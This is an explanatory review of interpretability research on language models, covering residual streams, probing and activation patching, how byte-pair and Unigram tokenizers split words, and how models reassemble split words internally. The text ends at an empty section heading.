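# Tokens and Human Concepts in Language Models

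## Tokens, residual-stream states and concepts

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, nearly all of which use a design called the transformer. Before a transformer processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary that the developers choose before training. A token is often a word or part of a word. The model then replaces each token with a list of numbers and does all its computation on such lists. People describe the same text by its words, the concepts it involves and the facts it states. Explaining a model's behaviour requires connecting its tokens and lists of numbers to these human descriptions, and it is far from obvious how well they correspond.

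### A grid of vectors

The computation can be pictured as a grid. Each column is a token's position in the sequence, and each row is a layer, one of the successive rounds of processing. Large models have dozens of layers. Each cell holds a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The bottom row contains the embeddings. The model learns one embedding vector for each vocabulary entry and uses the same vector wherever that token appears.

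Going up a column, the model never replaces the vector outright. It adds to it. For this reason Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, treat each column as a residual stream, a running total to which every block of the network contributes. In simplified notation, the vector $x_i^{l}$ at position $i$ after layer $l$ is

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

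where

$$a_i^{l} = \text{Attn}^{l}(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}), \qquad m_i^{l} = \text{MLP}^{l}(x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l}).$$

The term $x_i^{l-1}$ is whatever the column held one layer below. The term $a_i^{l}$ comes from attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between columns. An attention block consists of several heads working side by side. Each head gives a weight to every position from the first up to $i$, with the weights summing to one, passes the vectors at those positions through a learned matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. Positions after $i$ get no weight at all. The last term, $m_i^{l}$, comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which transforms the vector at position $i$ without any access to the others. It expands the vector into a longer list, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the list back to the original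 size. The entries of that longer list are the neurons. (Both blocks also rescale their input first, which the formula leaves out.)

At the top of the grid, the model multiplies the last position's vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The surrounding software picks a token and appends it, and the model computes a new column.

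Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a toy example of the different roles of attention heads and neurons. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". In their invented circuit, an attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" into the column for "Peace". One neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together, but not to either alone, and raises the score of "Prize". Real circuits are much messier, as they point out, but a neuron can still respond to both words only if something carries the earlier one into the later one's column.

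Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so when a text opens with "Angela Merkel", nothing in the column for "Angela" can depend on "Merkel", at any layer. The same first token could have led to "Angela Davis", so the model can't determine which Angela is meant until the end of the name at the earliest.

### Concepts, facts and the words for them

A concept is a category or idea that a person can apply to many cases, such as "capital city" or "dishonest". A fact links a particular subject to an attribute through a relation. For example, the relation "mother tongue" links Angela Merkel to German. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly treats conceptual understanding as linking the diverse manifestations of one thing, and factual knowledge as knowing connections that could have been otherwise.

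*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, uses "concept" more broadly, to mean any distinct, reusable unit of information that stays recognisable across contexts, even if it has no natural human description. This definition allows for concepts that only a machine has. Under it, whether a model has concepts is a much easier question to answer than whether it has human ones.

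Neither kind of concept is the same as a word. The word "bank" names two concepts, a financial institution and the side of a river, and only the surrounding sentence shows which is meant. A concept can also lack a basic word of its own. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue where English has one, yet English speakers can see the difference. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) uses this example to separate having a word from having a representation. So even a token that spells a word exactly, with a space before it, does not determine a concept. The embedding of "bank" in the bottom row is identical for both meanings, so the model has to infer the meaning from context.

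*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that people in different cultures and languages categorize the world differently, so a model could match the categories of the dominant group in its training text and still seem foreign to everyone else.

### Reading a vector and swapping one

Nobody can recognize the concept "French" by reading the several thousand numbers in a residual-stream state, so researchers mostly rely on two kinds of experiment. The difference between them matters for almost every claim about what a model represents.

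Probing is the simpler method. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of testing whether the first hidden layer of a model that translates between English and French carries information about the input language. The researcher runs many sentences through the model, saves the layer's activations $h$, labels each as English or French, and trains a probe to predict the label, typically with a formula as simple as $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. If the probe predicts well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the layer carries that information. But a flexible enough probe can learn the task by itself, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with a probe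 trained on random labels.

Activation patching tests a stronger claim, that a particular activation helps determine the model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one activation, such as the output of one MLP, with its saved value. If the score of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", that activation helped to determine the answer. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the difference between the two landmarks affects the answer.

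However, this kind of patching only detects components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the swap neither changes nor reveals any machinery that handles those shared properties. The direction of copying also matters. In the Nobel example, suppose activations from the "Nobel Peace" run are copied one at a time into a run on two random words. Of the head, the neuron and the two embeddings, only the neuron's output restores "Prize", because it already combines everything upstream. If activations are instead copied from the random-word run into the "Nobel Peace" run, replacing any one of the four breaks the answer. Copying into the random-word run thus tests what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying into the working run tests what is necessary to maintain it. A report that patching had no effect is hard to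 interpret without knowing which direction was used.

Information is *available* if a probe can read it and *used* if the model's output depends on it. A probe alone shows only that information is available, since a column can carry information from earlier processing that no later block uses.

In letter counting, a probe can often recover the right count from a model's internal state even when the model answers wrongly. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, gave twelve open models of roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so blind guessing would score 33%. The base models scored close to that, and versions further trained to follow instructions reached only about 40%. Yet probes on the vector at the word's last token recovered the count with more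 than 80% accuracy in most layers, including when the model went on to give a wrong answer. In the one model they probed at several positions, probe accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, than at the end of the word. This suggests that the errors may arise between those two positions. These are small models of a 2024 generation, so the result is weak evidence about how well today's best models count.

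One can also go from a probe to a test of use. The method of *Amnesic Probing* (2020) deletes the information that a probe has found and checks whether behaviour changes. If the probe reads a property along a direction $w$, the researcher replaces $h$ with

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ and keeps the rest. A drop in performance is evidence of use. No drop is harder to read, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

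### Why the model's units need not match human ones

Nothing in the design forces a match with human concepts at any of the stages just described. Developers usually build the token vocabulary with a compression algorithm such as byte-pair encoding, which favours strings that make the text shorter. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, call such methods linguistically agnostic, meaning that the procedure has no information about what a word means or where its stem ends.

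Training adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and any internal scheme that achieves this is as good as any other. Even for an ordinary task, the scheme is sometimes one that a person would not have proposed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It used a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, where a person would add and carry. Researchers understood the method only after the network had learned it. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a similar case, in which a language model predicted line breaks by representing quantities as helical curves in six dimensions and rotating them.

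Attention further loosens the link between a token and the information represented at its position. Given the prompt "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the model might retrieve "German" at the end of the name, carry her identity forward and retrieve it at "is", or do some of the work in each place. The architecture only prevents the model from using the name at positions before it appears. The model therefore need not store the fact at "Merkel", even though a reader would naturally say it belongs there.

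The AI Alignment Forum post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that a network might really work by combining well-defined atomic variables, many of which correspond to nothing a person would recognise. Pierucci and colleagues try to strengthen the case by counting the ways to sort a network's possible internal states into two groups. A network with $N$ possible states allows $2^N$ ways, vastly more than anyone could describe. The count is correct but shows very little on its own, because almost all of those groupings are arbitrary, and the paper leaves it to experiment to determine which ones a trained model uses.

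However, people used concepts to write the text that models learn from. A model could memorise the continuations of "The capital of Kenya is" and "The capital of Peru is" separately, but an internal state that amounts to "a capital city comes next" works for both, and for phrasings that never occurred in training. Training a model to predict well should therefore favour something like the concept. Pierucci and colleagues expect a substantial overlap between model representations and human concepts for this reason, even though their paper is about alien representations.

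In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) reject the view that larger models will converge on human concepts. They argue that machines that surpass people will widen the gap between human and machine concepts. Their main examples are AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, and chess concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero and taught to four top grandmasters. These examples are weaker evidence about language models than they look, because AlphaZero learned by playing itself, without human games to imitate, whereas a language model learns from an enormous record of human thinking. The grandmasters also learned the concepts, so unfamiliar concepts are not necessarily beyond human understanding. A better example is the "sentiment neuron", a single unit in an earlier text model whose activity tracked fairly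 well whether a passage was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name than call it sentiment, because they think it probably differs from the human concept in systematic ways.

The argument for mismatch establishes that model units need not match human ones, but it does not show that they differ. For example, the tokenization algorithm has no linguistic aim, yet Zimmerman and colleagues find that some of its tokens are meaningful to people, perhaps because languages themselves evolved under pressure to be efficient.

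Existing successes don't settle the matter either, because probes need labels, and those come from people. Probes for truth, sentiment and refusal show that those concepts have some counterpart in the model, but not what share of the model's working parts they make up. Starting from the parts avoids that bias, but the choice of dataset can then bias the interpretation. Sharkey and colleagues report that people labelled directions in the activations of BERT, an older language model, using the texts that most activated each direction, and arrived at dramatically different meanings with different datasets.

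### Three questions to test

The question of whether the model's units match human ones is too broad to answer by measurement. It can be split into three narrower questions, each with its own kind of evidence.

A morpheme is the smallest meaningful piece of a word, such as "un-" or "-ness". We can test whether tokens match words and morphemes by comparing where the tokenizer splits text with where a linguist would, without examining the model's internals.

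Patching can test whether a model retrieves a fact at a particular token position. If the model retrieves Merkel's mother tongue in one column, only patching that column should change the answer. Probes help to find candidate columns, but a fact that a probe can read in a column may be a leftover or a copy.

A direction or neuron that matches the concept "capital city" should respond to capitals in all sorts of sentences and not to other things. Changing it should also alter what the model outputs about capitals. Many candidates meet only one of these two conditions.

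Tokens and residual-stream states can differ in how well they match human concepts. A model that receives words split badly into tokens may recombine the pieces a few layers later, and a clean direction for a concept may appear at a token position where a reader wouldn't expect it.

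## How text is cut into tokens, and how often the cuts match words and morphemes

Nearly all current language models have vocabularies built with byte-pair encoding (BPE), according to *MinGram* (Land, 2026). Philip Gage published the algorithm in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to machine translation, where a fixed list of whole words fails on new names and on German compounds such as *Abwasserbehandlungsanlage* (sewage treatment plant). The goal was a small vocabulary that still kept texts short. Any match between BPE's tokens and morphemes has to come from the statistics of letters.

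### Byte-pair encoding, merge by merge

Consider how BPE handles a corpus of sixteen words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. BPE starts from single characters and puts a mark, written · here, at the end of each word. It counts every pair of neighbouring symbols, joins the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and repeats both steps until the vocabulary reaches the size the developers chose. If pairs tie, this version joins the one it meets first. At the start, e + s, s + t and t + · each occur nine times (six in "newest", three in "widest"), so it joins e + s, which it meets first.

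| Merge | Pair | Count | New token | "newest" is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es | n e w es t · |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est | n e w est · |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· | n e w est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo | n e w est· |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low | n e w est· |
| 6 | n + e | 6 | ne | ne w est· |
| 7 | ne + w | 6 | new | new est· |
| 8 | new + est· | 6 | newest· | newest· |

To tokenize new text, the software breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order they were learned. The corpus doesn't contain "lowest", but the first five merges produce low + est·, which is where a linguist would cut the word. This match is partly luck, since "-er" is also a morpheme but occurs only twice in the corpus, so "lower" is still low + e + r + · after all eight merges.

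After merge 7, "newest" is also split as a linguist would split it, into new + est·, but merge 8 joins the pieces into a single token. "New" is encoded as new + ·, so the two words have no token in common. Their embeddings are learned separately, and any connection between them has to come from training. Only the counts determine which pieces are merged. If "newest" had occurred four times instead of six, eight merges would have left it as new + est·. With seven more merges on the original corpus, all four of its words become single tokens, but "lowest", which never occurred, is still split into its two morphemes, low + est·.

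Commercial tokenizers work the same way on a much larger scale. Haslett and Cai (2025) point out in *How Much Semantic Information is Available in Large Language Model Tokens?* that "telecommunications" and "disproportionately" are single tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary of about 100,000. The GPT tokenizers start from bytes, the small numbers in which computers store text, rather than from characters. They also attach the preceding space to a word's first token instead of marking where the word ends, so the "bat" at the start of "baton" is a different token from the "bat" inside "verbatim".

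### The Unigram method

The main alternative, which Taku Kudo introduced in 2018, works in the other direction. Unigram training starts with a huge list of candidate strings, typically a million, estimates a probability for each, and prunes the least useful until the list is short enough. There is no merge history. To tokenize a word, the software picks the split $s_1, \dots, s_k$ with the largest product

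$$p(s_1)\, p(s_2) \cdots p(s_k).$$

Suppose "new" has probability 0.01 and "est" 0.02. Their product is 0.0002, so "newest" stays whole only if its own probability is higher than that. A Unigram tokenizer can therefore split a word into its stem and ending even when the whole word is in the vocabulary.

In Land's examples, BPE cuts "spaceship" into sp + aces + hip, while Unigram gives space + ship. But BPE correctly splits "outspoken" into out + spoken, while Unigram produces outs + po + ken.

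### Scoring tokens against morphemes

Examples like these are easy to cherry-pick, so researchers score tokenizers on thousands of words. The usual measures are precision, the share of the tokenizer's cuts that fall on a morpheme boundary, and recall, the share of morpheme boundaries that the tokenizer cuts. If the reference split is book + s and the tokenizer produces boo + k + s, one of its two cuts is right and it finds the only boundary, so precision is 1/2 and recall is 1. Recall alone is misleading, because a tokenizer that splits every word into letters has perfect recall.

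The broadest test of this kind is MorphScore, which Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor (2025), in *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages*, extended from 22 languages to 70. They derived the reference splits automatically from a collection of grammatically annotated texts, which lists each word with its dictionary form. The longest string that "launched" shares with "launch" counts as the stem, and the rest counts as a prefix or suffix. This crude method never finds more than three morphemes in a word, mostly covers grammatical endings rather than compounds, and cannot handle Arabic pairs like *kataba* ("he wrote") and *kātib* ("writer"), whose shared root is a set of consonants with changing vowels between them. By default, the score also leaves out any word that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as "newest" after merge 8.

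The results below are for the tokenizers of Meta's Llama 3 and XGLM and Google's Gemma 3. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

| Language | Llama 3 | Gemma 3 | XGLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.91 |
| German | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.23 | 0.63 / 0.77 |
| Spanish | 0.10 / 0.14 | 0.15 / 0.19 | 0.63 / 0.77 |
| Turkish | 0.18 / 0.48 | 0.20 / 0.51 | 0.38 / 0.65 |
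| Tamil | 0.08 / 0.92 | 0.14 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.68 |

English results are a misleading guide to other languages. When Llama 3's tokenizer splits a word, more than half of its cuts fall on morpheme boundaries in English, compared with about one in fourteen in German. In Tamil, the tokenizer finds 92% of morpheme boundaries because it cuts almost everywhere, so precision (the share of cuts that fall on boundaries) matters too.

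The reference splits are uncertain. Stephen and Libovický (2026), in *Evaluating Morphological Plausibility of Subword Tokenization via Statistical Alignment with Morpho-Syntactic Features*, point out that one German database divides *Wolkenkratzer* ("skyscraper") into Wolke + n + kratz + er and another leaves it whole. Their alternative measure needs no reference splits. It uses words labelled with grammatical features such as "plural" or "past tense" and estimates how reliably each token predicts a feature. A token like "ed", which often appears in past-tense verbs, scores higher than an arbitrary fragment. Across ten languages, this score correlates closely with boundary recall, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 in its best general setting. It correlates poorly with precision, so it may overrate tokenizers that split words into many pieces.

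By this measure Unigram generally beats BPE, and smaller vocabularies do better than large ones. The second finding is what the toy corpus would lead one to expect, since later merges glue stems to their endings. Land used the same score on tokenizers with about 33,000 learned tokens and got 0.98 for Unigram against 0.43 for BPE in English, and 2.02 against 1.21 in Finnish. (The numbers have no natural scale and are only useful for comparison.)

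### Whether better-aligned tokens make better models

Arnett and colleagues also tested whether alignment correlates with performance. They collected published results for five model families on seven tasks, including reasoning, topic classification and subject-verb agreement, and controlled for model size and each language's share of the training data. Alignment explained almost none of the variation in performance ($R^2$ = 0.024 using recall and 0.005 using precision), and the small correlation was negative.

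I would not take the minus sign to mean that morphemes are harmful.

 

The tokenizers with the highest recall are often those that split words into many small pieces in languages with little training data, and models do badly in those languages for other reasons too. The comparison also covers only a handful of tokenizers, and the models that use them differ in many other ways, so it can't show what would happen if developers changed only the tokenizer.

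In *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025) trained 72 small models in English, Hindi and Telugu, varying the tokenizer while holding the other settings fixed. Telugu, a language of southern India, builds long words from many suffixes, and they assembled about 8,000 reference splits for it. Across 18 Telugu tokenizers, recall against these splits had a rank correlation of 0.48 with performance on three tasks that depend on sentence structure: tagging parts of speech, finding names and parsing grammar. When they controlled for the tokenization algorithm, the link remained for those tasks but not for the others.

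The tokenization algorithm mattered far more. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, plain Unigram averaged 77.3 over all Telugu tasks and plain BPE averaged 65.8. Splitting words into approximate morphemes first raised BPE's average only to 67.3 and made Unigram slightly worse. The evidence for alignment is thin because it rests on 18 data points and many statistical tests, with p-values only a little under 0.05. The models were also tiny, with 8.5 million parameters excluding embeddings.

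The gap between algorithms may not hold in other settings either. Land trained larger English models, twenty for each tokenizer, and found that the Unigram models predicted held-out text only about 0.15% better than the BPE models. Such differences can be so small partly because a model can rebuild words from their pieces in its early layers.

### Meaning in tokens that are not morphemes

Haslett and Cai argue that comparing tokens with morphemes misses much of what tokens offer. Three generations of OpenAI's tokenizers split "encodings" into enc + odings and "encodified" into enc + od + ified, although OpenAI's documentation suggests that they will often split "encoding" into encod + ing. A linguist would not cut the words there, but they still share the token "enc", and a model could learn something from that.

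To measure how common this is, they ran tens of thousands of frequent words in each of 41 languages through the tokenizers of GPT-2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They then compared three kinds of word pairs: pairs that share a token, as "baton" and "bathe" share "bat"; pairs that share a string of the same length as a token, as "baton" and "glutton" share "ton"; and random pairs. For each pair, they computed how similar the words are in meaning, using older models that represent a word by the contexts in which it occurs.

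For all three tokenizers, pairs that shared a token were more similar than pairs in either control group. In Tagalog, the average similarity was 0.201 for pairs sharing a GPT-4 token, 0.178 for pairs sharing a string of matching length and 0.135 for random pairs. About two thirds of the difference between token-sharing pairs and random pairs therefore comes from sharing letters at all.

Some of the remaining advantage comes from shared morphemes that the tokens don't match exactly. When two words shared both a token and a morpheme, the token was spelled like the morpheme in only 42% of cases for GPT-4o and 21% for GPT-2. Pairs with a token but no morpheme in common were also more similar than the controls. The proposed explanation is that such words are historically related, as "purse" and "bursary" are, but a program identified the morphemes and may have missed some. In Chinese, the characters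 for "suffer" and "dig" share a GPT-4 token made of their first two bytes, and both contain the component that means "hand".

GPT-4's tokens carried more meaning than length-matched strings only in languages written in Latin or Cyrillic script. In Arabic, 63% of the sampled words begin with the same byte, so that byte reveals almost nothing about any of them. GPT-4o's larger vocabulary fixed this for most languages. Even in the Latin alphabet, sharing one vocabulary across languages creates false friends. For example, the French word *lapin* ("rabbit") is split into *lap* and *in*, which are both English words.

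The study shows that information about meaning is available in the tokens, but not whether models use it. Haslett and Cai tested whether GPT-4's exam scores in different languages were linked to how informative each language's tokens are. They found no significant overall effect after accounting for how much web text a language has and how far its spelling is from English. Some results suggested that informative tokens help in languages with little web text, but such languages, Afrikaans for example, are often close relatives of English, which could explain their good scores equally well.

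### Letting the model choose the boundaries

BPE and Unigram fix the vocabulary before the language model's training begins. If morphemes were the best units for predicting language, a model that learns where to split text while learning to predict it should learn to split it into morphemes. *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?* (Vemula and Krishnamurthy, 2026) compares two such designs in 18 languages.

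A subword segmental language model (SSLM) sums the probabilities of every way of dividing the text into pieces, so training shifts probability towards the divisions that make the text easiest to predict. An H-Net takes raw bytes as input and uses a small network to estimate whether each byte should start a new chunk. A larger network then processes one vector per chunk.

The two designs produced very different units. On MorphScore's reference splits, the SSLMs' F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) ranged from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi. They consistently scored above BPE but, in many languages, below Unigram. The H-Nets scored below 0.1 in every language.

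The changes during training are more informative than the final scores. In English, the SSLM divided "reaping" into rea + ping at step 2,200 and into reap + ing by step 2,950. In Tamil, it correctly divided one verb form, *vaku* + *ttu*, as early as step 450, but later switched to a wrong division. Training rewards prediction, and the morpheme boundary evidently wasn't the most useful place to cut that word. The researchers also helped the SSLMs by supplying a list of 10,000 frequent words and capping pieces at five characters.

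The H-Nets' low scores need careful interpretation, because MorphScore counts only boundaries inside words and these H-Nets cut mostly at spaces. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) saw the same tendency when they introduced the design in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*. Their simplest version put most boundaries at spaces, and a two-level version grouped text into words and phrases such as "the backbone". When they deleted the spaces, the model often still cut between words, so it had learned more than to cut at spaces. An H-Net's cuts can therefore match words fairly well without matching the morphemes inside them.

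Results for Persian contradict each other. *H-Net++* (2025) reports an F1 of 68.4% on morpheme boundaries for an ordinary H-Net and 73.8% for an improved one, but Vemula and Krishnamurthy found scores below 0.1 for Persian and 17 other languages. Model size may be one reason, since the ordinary H-Net in *H-Net++* had 248 million parameters and theirs had about 3 million. The two studies may also have scored boundaries differently, for instance if only one counted the easy boundaries between words.

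The amount of compression developers demand also affects where the cuts fall. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), an H-Net with 1.3 billion parameters and a fixed compression rate cut "checking" after "ch" and put the rest in a chunk with "the". It split "model" into three pieces. A version with an adaptive rate kept both words whole. These few examples aren't a measurement, but they suggest that learned segmentation still depends on a choice about compression, much as BPE segmentation depends on the number of merges.

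## How a model rebuilds words from their pieces

Llama 2's tokenizer cuts "northeastern" into n + ort + he + astern. None of the four pieces means north or east, so the model has to assemble the word from the sequence, a process researchers call detokenization. Information only moves forward through the text, so the position of "astern" is the first where the model can represent the whole word. Most of the evidence that models rebuild words comes from this last position.

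### Early evidence from the last token

The "northeastern" example comes from *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024). The paper follows up a 2022 observation by Elhage and colleagues, who noticed neurons in early layers that fire on the last token of split words, famous people's names and commands in the typesetting language LaTeX. These few neurons suggest that a model may assemble words from their tokens, but they don't show whether it assembles most words this way.

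Feucht and colleagues tested whether the last column simply stores copies of the earlier tokens by training linear probes to read the current token and its neighbours from each column. At the last token of a split word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for the preceding tokens and for the current one. Other tokens showed no such drop. They propose that this "erasure" occurs because the model overwrites information about the pieces as it forms a representation of the whole. However, a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is gone, because the information may have moved to directions that the probe doesn't read.

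Erasure is also a poor detector of individual words. Feucht and colleagues scored strings by how far the probes' confidence dropped between layers 1 and 9, and lowered the score when the model also lost tokens from outside the string. On Wikipedia text, 45% of the strings this method picked out for Llama 2 were split words or names, but it found less than 2% of all split words. For Llama 3, only 5% of the strings it picked out were words or names, and many of the others were longer phrases such as "gold medalists".

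Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, read the words out more directly. They artificially split single-token words ("cats" into ca + ts) and compared the vector at the last piece with every embedding in the vocabulary. At layer 15 of Llama 2 7B, the closest embedding was the original word's in more than 80% of cases. For words split by a typo, the figure peaked at about 40%.

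Words that the tokenizer itself splits have no embedding of their own to compare with, so Kaplan and colleagues replaced X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)" with the vector of the word's last token and checked whether the model wrote the word. The model wrote 64% of the words when the vectors came from the best layers (5 to 7), and it wrote 77.4% of them with a vector from at least one layer. The remaining 22.6% may be words that the model never assembles or words that this prompt fails to extract.

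The researchers concluded that models have an inner lexicon larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary, and that the MLPs supply its entries. In only about 5% of layers did the MLP output resemble the whole word, but removing those outputs cut the recovery of words such as eat + ing from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs made little difference. These outputs also affect the model's answers. When the researchers split a country's name in two, Llama 2 named the country's capital correctly 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 41% when they removed the outputs that resembled the name, and to 74% when they removed random outputs.

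A model might also track which word it is processing. In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Neel Nanda gave GPT-2 Small a fixed opening of 19 tokens followed by seven random words of one to three tokens each. A probe on the vector at a word's last token, after layer 3, could often distinguish the second word from the third, even when the token position was the same. The probe worked better for early words than for late ones. Such a count could help attention heads find the previous word however many tokens it has. Nanda describes the work as a few hours of rough experiments. Token position was still correlated with word position, and he didn't test whether the model uses the count.

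### How "po" and "or" become "poor"

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, give the most detailed account so far of how the pieces combine. Their main experiments use Llama 2 7B, whose 32 layers they number from 0, so that "layer 1" is the second layer. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they take English words that exist as single tokens and split them artificially. The intact word then serves as a reference. They define *canonicity* as the cosine similarity

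$$\text{canonicity} = \frac{h_{\text{split}} \cdot h_{\text{whole}}}{\lVert h_{\text{split}} \rVert \, \lVert h_{\text{whole}} \rVert},$$

where $h_{\text{split}}$ is the residual-stream vector at the last piece after layer 30, and $h_{\text{whole}}$ is the vector for the intact word at the same layer. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The final layer would be a worse place to measure this, because it reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

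Canonicity tracks behaviour fairly well. In the top fifth of splits by canonicity, the model's most likely next token is the same as after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the bottom fifth.

The word "advanced" shows what a low value means in practice. After ad + vanced, the model's predictions are almost the same as after the intact word, with continuations such as "technology". After advance + d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if "d" began "draft" or "diet". Linguists would prefer the second split because it keeps the verb whole, but "d" can begin or end thousands of words, whereas "vanced" is rarely anything but the end of "advanced". This may be one reason why alignment with morphemes predicts so little about a model's performance. The distinctiveness of the pieces can't fully explain which splits work, however, since g + ender scores 0.98 and ge + nder only 0.36.

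Busigin and Pinter built thousands of word pairs, each with one successful split and one failed split, to separate attention's role from the MLP's. In some pairs the words share their last token, as in po + or (canonicity 0.91) and err + or (0.48). In others they share their first token, as in fo + lder (0.94) and fo + od (0.51).

Consider the pair that shares "or". The column for "or" starts from the same embedding in both runs, so any later difference must come from "po" or "err", and only attention can bring it over. The researchers patch one component's output at "or" from the po + or run into the err + or run and measure how close the result is to the vector for "poor". The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

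$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{c_{\text{patched}} - c_{\text{failed}}}{c_{\text{successful}} - c_{\text{failed}}}.$$

Each $c$ is a similarity to the intact word of the *successful* split, here "poor". Patching the attention output of layer 1 raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful splits. The patch therefore closed (0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44), or 53%, of the gap. No other single component at any layer had as large an effect, and patches before layer 1 had no effect.

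Busigin and Pinter also applied the same patch to ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Layer 1 attention carries information between ordinary words too, so the result might have had little to do with detokenization. On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 50.8% of the gap for split words and 6.2% for ordinary word pairs.

The results are different when the pair shares its first token. Both fo + lder and fo + od receive nearly the same vector from "fo", and patching the attention output of layer 1 closes only 1% of the gap. Attention still contributes, but its output depends on the first token and carries no signal about whether the model will rebuild the word. In these pairs, patching the output of the layer 1 MLP closes 53% of the gap. The MLP receives both the vector from "fo" and the local embedding of "lder" or "od", and how it combines them accounts for much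 of the difference between success and failure.

Both patches also changed the model's predictions. With the attention patch, the most likely next token was the same as after the successful split's intact word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. The MLP patch raised the match rate from 1.9% to 26.8%. Patching in activations from an unrelated word had almost no effect.

Three heads in layer 1 account for most of attention's effect, and together they close 39% of the gap. The vectors they write have an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the whole word, so attention doesn't supply a finished word. Busigin and Pinter describe its contribution as a nudge, which the MLP combines with the piece already in the column. Attention and the MLP divide the work in the same way in the toy "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit.

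### Dictionary lookup or gradual composition

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLPs as retrieving a word from storage. Busigin and Pinter tested this by multiplying the layer 1 MLP's output at the last piece by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity was 0.78 when the output was removed (a factor of 0), rose steadily to 0.95 at the normal strength of 1, and then declined. They take the absence of any step or threshold to rule out discrete lookup, because a dictionary lookup either succeeds or fails.

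The smooth curve counts against the simplest dictionary account, but less strongly than they suggest. The experiment scales the MLP's output. Even if the MLP had looked up a stored vector for "poor", adding half of that vector could move the column part of the way. A sharper test would gradually weaken the attention signal going into the MLP and check whether the output fades or switches off. Kaplan and colleagues also describe a "soft" lexicon, in which the model combines several vectors to form a word and may retrieve the same word at more than one layer. This makes the two accounts more similar than the word "lexicon" suggests.

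The two studies also give different timings because they measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues find artificially split words most readable around layer 15, while Busigin and Pinter place the main step at layer 1. Patching the whole column after layer 2 closes at least 80% of the gap, so the column already contains enough for later layers to finish rebuilding the word, even if it does not yet resemble the word's embedding.

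### Longer words and other models

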